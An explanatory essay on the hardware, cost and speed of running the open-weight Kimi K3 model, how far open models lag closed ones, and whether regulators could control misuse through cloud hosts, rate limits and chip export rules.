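*Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, written before the weights came out, estimated that the model uses 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. This estimate, 16/896 of the total, covers only the 16 experts chosen out of 896. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, posted with the weights, gives 104 billion, which includes the parts that every token passes through. The layer sizes on the card imply about 49 billion weights for the 16 chosen experts and 55 billion for everything else.

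The size of the file causes similar confusion. Moonshot stores K3's weights in a 4-bit format, and 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each would be 1.4 terabytes. The real file is 1,561 gigabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the parts that Moonshot left out of the 4-bit conversion, including the attention layers (which relate each token to the earlier text) and the part that reads images. The 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the average to 4.25 bits. With the other parts at 16 bits, the sum works out:

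2.72 trillion expert weights × 4.25 bits ≈ 1,446 GB
55 billion other weights × 16 bits ≈ 111 GB

That makes 1,557 GB, within 4 GB of the real file.

The extra 160 GB determines which servers can run the model. Accelerators usually come eight to a server. Eight of Nvidia's B200s, with 192 GB of memory each, have 1,536 GB in total, which would be enough for a 1.4-terabyte file but is 25 GB too little for the actual one. Eight B300s, with 288 GB each, have 2,304 GB, which is enough to hold the file.

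| Accelerators | Total memory | Does K3 fit? | Price per hour at Spheron, 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | No | – |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | Yes, with 743 GB to spare | $53.92 |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | Yes | $83.52 |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | Yes, but with little working space | $70.40 |
| 32 H200s | 4,512 GB | Yes | $106.24 |

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models, gives the same minimum of eight B300s, eight of AMD's MI355Xs or sixteen B200s. It says the model can "barely fit" in a single B300 server. Although that leaves 743 GB of memory spare, a busy service fills it with its customers' conversations, so vLLM's set-up guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several servers for real traffic.

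Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends systems with 64 or more accelerators, because K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share very fast connections. This suits a company that has thousands of customers and wants to keep the cost of each token low, but 64 accelerators is eight times what a single organisation needs to get the model working.

The small hosting company umans.ai tested the minimum hardware in practice and reported the results in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. It had K3 running for customers on the day the weights appeared, without advance notice or any agreement with Moonshot. Its first set-up, two servers with eight B200s each, could safely handle only two long-running agents at a time (an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools). A single server with eight B300s did much better. It took 16 new requests at once, each about 8,000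 tokens long, and gave every user at least 32 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

### Buying and renting the machine

Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* estimates that a complete server with eight B300s costs $400,000 to $500,000 or more. Narahari (2026), in *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*, puts a single card at around $53,000, or $424,000 for eight without the rest of the server. Neither is an official price, but they are close enough to use $450,000 as an estimate. The eight H100s that could run Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000 in early 2025. The strongest open-weight model still runs on one machine, but that machine now costs roughly twice as much.

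Renting is much cheaper than buying for anyone who needs the model for only a few days or weeks. Narahari reports a median of $66.48 an hour for eight B300s in August 2026. In October, Thunder Compute (2026) found list prices from $7.10 an hour per chip at the cloud company Modal to $17.80 at Amazon, or $57 to $142 for eight. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists a whole server from $40,228 a month, or about $55 an hour. At Narahari's median, a customer could rent continuously for nine months before spending $450,000.

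Almost all of these figures come from companies that sell computing power, and the figures change quickly. Spheron saw the price of H100s double in an afternoon. Its prices in the table are for spot capacity, which the provider can take back without notice. Losing one chip stops the whole model because each chip holds a different share of the experts.

### What the FLOP count leaves out

Suppose somebody uses K3 to process ten million tokens, about 7.5 million English words:

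2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
10⁷ tokens × 2.1 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

An H100 working at its peak speed would finish the arithmetic in 35 minutes. The EU's training-compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is nearly five million times that amount.

No real machine comes close to that. Spheron measured Kimi K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 successor with a file of the same size, on eight B300s. The server generated 2,073 tokens a second with 64 requests running at once. At that rate, ten million tokens take 80 minutes and cost about $67. So eight of Nvidia's newest chips take more than twice as long as one older chip would in theory.

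A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can compute with them, and this limits the speed of a single conversation more than the arithmetic does. For each token, K3 uses about 26 GB of expert weights and 111 GB of other weights. DataPacket lists the B300's memory speed as 8 terabytes a second, so eight B300s can read 64 terabytes a second, enough for at most about 470 tokens a second in a single conversation. One H100 could do the arithmetic for ten times as many tokens. A server gets past the memory limit by working on many conversations together, so that one read of the shared weights serves all of them.

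A user running one conversation at a time gets much less for the money than someone running 64 agents in parallel. The fastest single stream that umans.ai cites on eight B300s is 172 tokens a second. At that speed, ten million tokens would take 16 hours and cost about $870, while Moonshot would charge $150 to generate them.

Another technique, speculative decoding, partly overcomes the memory limit. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. vLLM's developers used it to raise K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen GB300s, a version of the B300. On a busy service it can reduce total output, which fell by 27% when umans.ai tried it with eight agents at once.

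The chips also need time to exchange results, which a FLOP count does not include. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) reports simulations of K3 in which communication between chips took 89.4% of the average running time across 192 configurations.

The worst case is a machine that has enough memory in total but the wrong kind of chip. H100s can't calculate directly with 4-bit weights, so they expand them to 16 bits as they go, and K3 nearly fills their memory. In theory, 32 H100s can do enough arithmetic to produce about 150,000 K3 tokens a second, but Spheron cites one such cluster that produced 5.8 tokens a second for a single conversation and 14 for four at once.

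The number of tokens is also easy to underestimate. K3 always reasons at length before it answers, and the reasoning tokens count. Input tokens count too, and each takes about as much arithmetic as an output token unless the server can reuse earlier results. A long programming job may process ten million tokens by rereading the same files.

Chip-hours give a fairer comparison than FLOP. The 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier example used 10,000 H100s for 39 days, or 9.4 million chip-hours. Ten million tokens from K3.1 Pro take about 11 chip-hours, on better chips. The ratio of training to inference is almost five million in FLOP but less than 900,000 in chip-hours, which is still very large. Adjusting for the speed of the chips would lower it further.

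A provider can serve so many people that its inference compute approaches that of a regulated training run, even if it isn't a large AI company. The company umans.ai, for example, processes about a trillion tokens a week across all its models. If each token took as much compute as a newly processed K3 token, the total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 weeks. The real total is lower because some of the input is reused.

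### Running a model on less

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually train in 16-bit numbers. To convert a group of weights to 8 bits, a program finds the largest value in the group, scales all the weights so that this value just fits the smaller format, and rounds each one to the nearest number the format allows. It saves the scaling factor so that the chip can undo the scaling later. Rounding makes the weights slightly less accurate, but the model's answers often change very little. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose developers converted about 94% of the weights this way, cutting the file from 63.5 GB to 32 GB.

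Storing each weight in four bits halves the model's size again, but the weight can then take only 16 different values. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, because the originals would not fit on the available chips. A 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, runs on four B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. So in April the best Chinese open-weight models needed half the hardware that K3 needed in July.

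Rounding saves less memory with K3 because Moonshot already trained the model to work at four bits, by including the rounding in the later stages of training. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, compared with about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Shrinking it further would mean going down to two or three bits, which usually does more damage. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 at 16 bits, so converting its 753 billion weights to four bits would give a file of about 400 GB. That would fit on two B300s, which cost around $13 an hour at Spheron's prices. The two models are almost the same size to download, but the four-bit version of GLM-5.2 needs only about a quarter of the hardware K3 does.

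Ordinary server memory is another option. It costs much less per gigabyte than accelerator memory but is far slower. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, one user sketched a machine that would keep K3's experts in 1.5 terabytes of second-hand server memory and everything else on two old data-centre cards. The user estimated that it would cost $6,230 to $9,150 and generate three to six tokens a second. Nobody had built it, and other users disputed the price. One put 1.5 terabytes of current server memory at about $50,000. Another quoted prices that come to about $22,000 for second-hand memory of the older type.

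The speed estimate is also too high, because it relies on the old figure of 50 billion active weights. The other 55 billion take up 111 GB, and the two cards hold only 64 GB, so the rest would have to come from the slow memory as well. At the bandwidth the user assumed, the maximum speed would be about four tokens a second, and ten million tokens would take at least 29 days. A patient person with a few questions could tolerate that speed, but it is far too slow for running dozens of agents.

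The approach works for smaller models. Another user in the same discussion reported running DeepSeek V4 Flash, compressed to two bits, at about 15 tokens a second on server processors alone and more than 30 with two gaming cards. The servers cost around $5,000.

The last way to save hardware is to use a smaller, distilled model. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 33 billion weights. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, equalling the score of OpenAI's o1-mini from four months earlier. At four bits per weight it fits in less than 20 GB, so a good gaming graphics card can run it.

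### How far behind the published models are

Cheap hardware matters less if the models that run on it are far behind the best hosted ones. Researchers usually measure this lag as the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and seven points. Neither estimate includes GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Epoch AI's data give Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the eight-point gap.

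The most recent figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well to the day the open model's weights became public. He used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time.

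By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days, and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1, when it came out on 4 November 2026. Raschka put it 93 days behind on 3 December, counting the 29 days since its release. Measured this way, the lag grows each day until the next open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

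Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on specific tasks and in simulated computer networks. It concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI also found the open models much cheaper to run, and warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

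A single strong closed model can suddenly lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend. In September, five months later, a Z.ai model could reportedly write exploits at about that level, which puts the lag within AISI's range.

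Most people cannot run any of these leading open-weight models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that someone with a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, then under $2,500, would be 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. For example, a Qwen model with about 31 billion weights, from July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, a level that OpenAI's o3-mini had passed six months earlier.

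The lag for open-weight models of any size is three or four months, so this suggests that somebody with only a gaming card is a further two to nine months behind. This difference is rough, because the estimates use different tests and the one for gaming cards is more than a year old. Epoch also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

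### The falling price of a given ability

The strongest open-weight model today needs a bigger machine than the strongest one two years ago, but any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

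These are prices per task, not prices of machines. They fall because chips improve, smaller models catch up with larger ones, and hosts learn to serve more users from each server. Someone who runs a model alone benefits from better chips and smaller models, but not much from hosts' improvements in serving many users. The price of a given ability on private hardware therefore probably falls more slowly than Epoch's figure, though still quickly.

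### How the choice of benchmark changes the lag

The same model can look a few months or more than a year behind closed models, depending on the test. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, came out in March 2025 and is in Epoch's data on gaming cards. On LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, a closed model had first reached the same rating less than five months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, a closed model had first reached the same score more than a year earlier.

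Kimi K3's results are just as uneven. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, but lost by 43.5 to 53.3 on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

Fable's safeguards explain part of this. According to Moonshot's notes, the safeguards passed requests to an older model on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, so the score of 35 partly measures the older model. Benchmarks run this way understate the gap between the two models' capabilities, probably most in hacking and biology, where hosted models refuse most often.

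Small changes in how a tester runs a benchmark also matter. Moonshot's launch post gave K3 88.3 and Fable 84.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The later model card gave Fable 88.0, which removed most of K3's lead although neither model had changed. Moonshot itself says that K3's user experience is noticeably worse than that of the best closed models, which K3's scores alone would not show.

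Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lag he measures compares only publicly available models, so it understates how far ahead the leading companies are. But people can improve a published model after its release, for instance by fine-tuning it for one task or connecting it to better tools, so its score at release is not the highest it will reach.

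## Using inference compute as a point of control

Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs computing power to run them. A government could therefore try to regulate the companies that supply it, as it already regulates the supply for training. This would matter most if a model's abilities depended heavily on how much compute its user runs it with, as they increasingly have since late 2024.

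### Ability that the user pays for

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. Its score on a difficult mathematics test rose when OpenAI used more compute to train it to reason, and when the model used more compute on each question.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from February 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this could mean for regulators. He started from earlier research on the trade-off between the two kinds of compute. It suggested that using ten times as much compute on a question often helps as much as training the model with three to ten times as much. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

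effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. By this rule, the model performs like one trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, which is above the thresholds in both the EU and California.

The developer pays once for ability that comes from training, and the weights contain all of it, but the user pays for ability that comes from inference with every question. Ord imagined that training compute stopped growing at about the level of GPT-4 while inference compute per question grew a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost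 for a service as busy as the leading ones. Ord concluded that open-weight models would become much less valuable to their users and less dangerous.

Ord later tried to measure how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from inference. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older model he assumed it was built from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the newer model scored 6 percentage points higher when both wrote answers of the same length. Letting it reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, so inference accounted for 82% of the gain. The share was 63% on a test of graduate-level science and 92% on a mock mathematics competition.

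These figures come from one pair of models, and Ord had to guess which was the base. Anthropic had to train the model to make good use of long reasoning, and anyone with the weights would benefit from that training, so the figures don't mean that 82% of the ability is missing from the weights.

The October 2025 version of the argument is more cautious. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, wrote that inference scaling would "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models, where the February paper had said "lower". He had expected it to "derail" training thresholds, but now wrote that it would only "potentially" undermine them. He also cautioned that someone who wants a few answers, such as information that would help them get a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't have to pay for a service with millions of users. They can spend heavily on those few questions, so more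 models become good enough for the purpose.

Many methods of using more inference compute stop helping beyond a certain point, and a GPT-4-class model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

Training has kept growing, although Ord's scenario assumed it would stop. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as Kimi K2 had a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that inference costs are falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that needs a hundred times the usual spending today will cost the usual amount in under two years.

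### Inference inside training

A developer can also use inference compute before release to produce better training data. A reasoning model might write thousands of proofs and computer programs, and the developer would check them and train the next model on the best ones. The next model's weights then contain the result of inference the developer paid for, so publishing them gives away more than it would without this step.

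Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind used to master the board game Go in 2017. It started with an untrained neural network. Two copies played each other, each using a search program that ran the network thousands of times before choosing a move. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which improved the network and, in turn, the next round of searching.

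After 40 days of training, the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. The final network without search reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Anyone with its weights could therefore have played at that level using very little inference compute.

In October 2025 Ord noted that nobody had yet shown this cycle working for language models, and that it might run out of improvements quickly. But single rounds already work, as DeepSeek's small distilled version of R1 showed.

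Inference compute gives regulators more leverage over a published model when its users have to supply the compute, and less when the developer has already used it in training. Companies use some in training and leave some to users, and outsiders usually don't know the proportions.

Even in the favourable case, Ord doubts that the leverage would be easy to use. Training a large model works best in one place, whereas many providers can share its inference. He therefore expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to be less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

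### What a cloud host can find out

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for customer checks. American cloud companies would have to identify any customer whose compute use approached a threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. They would verify who really owned the customer, ask what the compute was for, keep records, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

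A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it can calculate a customer's maximum FLOP from the bill without looking at any data.

Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out of their scheme, and it would rarely reach their threshold anyway. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and K3 uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a customer could process about 10¹⁴ tokens with K3 before reaching the threshold. The hosting company umans.ai would need almost two years to process that many tokens for all its customers combined.

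Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave compute providers a wider job, including some oversight of deployment. They described four roles:

- **Securer.** The provider protects the weights and data on its machines from theft.
- **Record keeper.** It keeps information about who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- **Verifier.** It checks a customer's identity and whether what the customer reports about its work is plausible.
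- **Enforcer.** It limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

Cloud companies could control access to inference compute much as airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding. Heim and colleagues considered it highly feasible for cloud companies to keep records and close accounts, because they already do both. They judged the companies' security good enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not a determined government.

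A company that only rents out machines can't enforce a ban on a particular model, such as GLM-5.2, without inspecting its customers' code or data.

Large compute providers can often tell training from inference without reading customers' data. A customer who orders tens of thousands of accelerators with very fast links between them is probably training a large model. During training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send or receive little over the internet. A public chat service has continuous internet traffic that rises and falls with the time of day where its users live.

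Researchers have trained software to recognise these patterns. One classifier distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy on records of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves under fairly uniform conditions. A 5% error rate might also be too high, since a provider that checked 10,000 customers would misjudge about 500 of them. Customers could also disguise their work, though this would usually slow it down.

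When classification fails, billing records still give an upper limit on how much computing a customer did. A customer who rented ten servers for a week cannot have done more work on them than ten servers can do in that time.

### The American identification rule that never took effect

The United States came close to requiring some of these checks. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal would have carried out two presidential orders, a January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers and Biden's 2023 order on AI.

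According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would also have let the department restrict certain foreigners' access to American cloud services, and required providers to report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers no matter how little they bought, so they would have covered people who only ran a finished model, while the reporting requirement covered only training.

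*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to identity checks. It pointed to Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who got into American networks using valid accounts and stayed undiscovered for a long time. ITIF argued that checking identities might not have stopped them and could take money and attention from measures that do catch hackers.

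The rule stalled, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, listed it in 2025 as proposed but not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on training. The department does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the proposal since. The closest measure now in force is the November 2026 remote-access rule, which gives data-centre operators a strong reason to find out where their biggest customers are headquartered.

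### Three uses of the same model

How much a host would notice depends on the size of the job. For example, three people might want to misuse a published model the size of Kimi K3. The first wants it to work through a single dangerous technical problem, which takes 100,000 tokens. The second runs 100 hacking agents for ten million tokens each, or a billion in total. The third wants to hold a 10,000-token conversation with each of a billion people, for fraud or propaganda, which takes ten trillion tokens.

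| | One-off request | Agent campaign | Mass operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10⁵ | 10⁹ | 10¹³ |
| Arithmetic at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP a token | 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Share of the EU's 10²⁵ training threshold | 1/500,000,000 | 1/50,000 | 1/5 |
| Time for one H100 at peak speed | 20 seconds | 56 hours | 64 years |
| Time on a real server with eight B300s | About 10 minutes | 5.6 days | 153 years |
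| Approximate cost of renting the server | $54 for an hour | $7,000 | $70 million |

The server times use the speeds measured for K3 and its successor: 172 tokens a second for a single conversation and 2,073 when the server handles many at once. The times also assume that the model generates every token. Agents reread a lot of text, which the server can partly reuse, so a real campaign might be faster and cheaper.

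The one-off request is almost impossible to spot from usage alone. A company that rents out machines would see a one-hour server rental, and a company that sells K3 by the token would see about $1.50 in sales. The token seller could catch the request only by reading it or running a classifier on it.

The agent campaign is visible as a transaction but doesn't look suspicious. A small company might rent one server for six days to try out a model, and a billion tokens is about ten minutes of normal traffic for umans.ai. If the agents attacked other people's computers from the rented server, a host might notice unusual network connections, or the victims might complain, but nobody could detect the attacks from the amount of compute used.

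A host would notice the mass operation. Finishing within a year would take about 153 servers running continuously, with more than 1,200 accelerators in total, and a $70 million order for computing involves contracts and salespeople. Even so, the operation would use only a tenth of the compute that Egan and Heim suggested as the threshold for identifying customers. To catch the agent campaign, the threshold would have to be 100,000 times lower than theirs, and it would then cover practically everyone who rented a large server for a week.

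We can also use these numbers to test Ord's argument. Suppose the person with the one-off request increases the inference compute 10,000-fold to get a better answer. The request now uses as much compute as the agent campaign, but it still costs only about $7,000. A hundredfold increase for the mass operation would raise its cost to $7 billion. Inference scaling therefore makes it much harder to misuse a published model on a huge scale, but it does little to stop somebody who needs one very good answer.

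### Caps on inference and chips suited to it

A government could also limit inference directly, although none of the main threshold laws does so.

Companies already cap how many tokens a customer can use per minute, for reasons such as sharing capacity and preventing abuse. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 tokens of input a minute, and its highest standard tier allows up to 10 million. A billion tokens of input would take 23 days at the lower limit and 100 minutes at the higher one. Ten trillion would take more than 600 years at the lower limit and almost two years at the higher one. A regulator could require hosts to keep unidentified customers on the lower limit. That would hinder the agent campaign and rule out the mass operation, unless the organiser opened many accounts, but the one-off request would still take less than four minutes.

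A cap on the total capacity available to a company would work differently. The November 2026 rule acts roughly as such a cap on Chinese companies abroad. With the 300 or so chips it allows without a licence, even if they were as fast as a B300, a company would need four years for the mass operation but could finish the agent campaign within a day.

A cap low enough to prevent mass misuse would also shut down ordinary services. The small company umans.ai, for example, processes about 50 trillion tokens a year, five times as many as the mass operation, and nobody suggests that its customers are doing anything wrong. The cap would therefore need exceptions, and somebody would have to check what the exempted companies were doing.

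Export controls can also target the chips that are best for inference. The main American metric, total processing performance (TPP), measures arithmetic speed, but inference with large models usually depends more on memory speed. Nvidia took advantage of this when it designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's TPP but could read its memory slightly faster, at 4 terabytes a second against 3.35, so it could serve a single conversation about as quickly.

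The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 and chips with similar memory or connection speeds, then agreed that summer to let sales resume. Since December 2024 it has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators use. Under its January 2026 licensing policy, officials will consider exports to China case by case for chips within set limits on both memory speed and TPP.

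Limits on memory reduce how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast those copies run. The limits would matter more if each task took more inference, because a hundredfold increase would cut the number of tasks the same chips can do at once to a hundredth. They cannot stop a country that already has a few suitable servers from running a published model.

### Twenty mechanisms and who could defeat them

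*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, is the most systematic assessment so far of what regulators could do at the inference stage. Ansari lists twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is accurate, and seven for enforcement. They include counting tokens, checking user accounts, filtering answers, restricting where a model runs and switching it off.

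For fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, though a regulator could not necessarily rely on it. For example, providers report on their own safety tests, but outsiders have no technical way to confirm that the tests took place as described. Of the other five, Ansari expects two to be ready within two to three years. One of these would infer what kind of work a mixture-of-experts model is doing from a record of which experts it activates. Two more need years of research, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. The last, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative.

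Ansari then asked how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, none was adequate and seventeen failed, mostly because they rely on an honest provider to count tokens or apply filters, and a state with its own machines has no such provider.

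Three measures remained partly useful: secure hardware that certifies what it is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. Ansari includes rate limits on the grounds that a state would still need commercial platforms to reach a large scale. That seems doubtful for a country like China, which has its own data centres and cloud companies.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The ratings are also based on the practices of four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which mostly sell access to models on their own servers. Ansari excludes local use from the ratings because a published model running on somebody's own computer has no shared system that a regulator could monitor. The only option left for local use is to control the hardware, for example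 by registering who buys accelerators.

### Avoiding the host

Running a model on local hardware is the most obvious way to avoid using a cloud host, but it doesn't help everyone equally. At four tokens a second, the top speed of the second-hand machine proposed for K3, the one-off request would take seven hours and the agent campaign eight years. A $450,000 server could run the campaign in under six days, so an organised criminal group with enough money wouldn't need a host. The mass operation would need about $69 million of servers, which a chip seller would notice as easily as a cloud company would.

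An attacker can avoid controls on inference hardware altogether by running a smaller model on a laptop, if that model is good enough. Supporters of hardware controls reply that forcing attackers to use weaker models is still worth something while defenders prepare. That advantage lasts for as long as it takes small models to match the best ones, and someone with a single hard question can shorten that time by having the small model generate more reasoning before it answers.

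Foreign clouds are a bigger problem for any national rule. Heim and colleagues think international coordination is essential, since customers could otherwise move to a country with looser rules. They and Egan use banking as a model. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to apply them. Customers from those countries then face extra checks. The United States could press other countries to adopt similar standards for clouds by threatening to restrict their supply of chips, but this threat would have much less effect on a Chinese cloud that uses Huawei chips.

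International rules about inference might attract more countries than rules about training. Few countries have clusters large enough to train a leading model, but many have data centres that run such models and businesses that use them. Ansari argues that in much of the world, governments have real influence only at the stage when models are run.

Customers can also split their work between providers. Bank customers have long used a similar tactic. After American law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, people began breaking large sums into smaller deposits, and Congress eventually made that a crime. Enforcement mattered as much as the rule, because banks largely ignored the reporting requirement until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

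An inference job would be easy to split among providers because its parts don't have to communicate. Spread evenly over the 209 companies that rent out AI chips, even the mass operation would need less than one server at each. Its organiser would still have to create 209 convincing customer identities and pay all the bills, which would leave evidence for investigators. But no single provider would see the pattern, so providers would have to share information about their customers to detect it. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors.

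More monitoring would also reduce privacy. Ansari compares checking individual requests to communications surveillance rather than to financial reporting, and it's unclear how much of this checking European or American privacy law would permit. Lawyers and hospitals that use open-weight models to keep their files confidential would have good reason to avoid a host that reads everything they send.

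Rules based on volume are much less intrusive, because the host needs only the information on its bills. Secure hardware might one day let a customer prove which model it is running without showing the host anything else, but developers have not yet made this work reliably at scale. A host can detect the mass operation from its bills but learn almost nothing about the other two uses. To find the one-off request, it would have to read what its customers write, and someone planning a serious crime could avoid that by renting a bare server for an hour.
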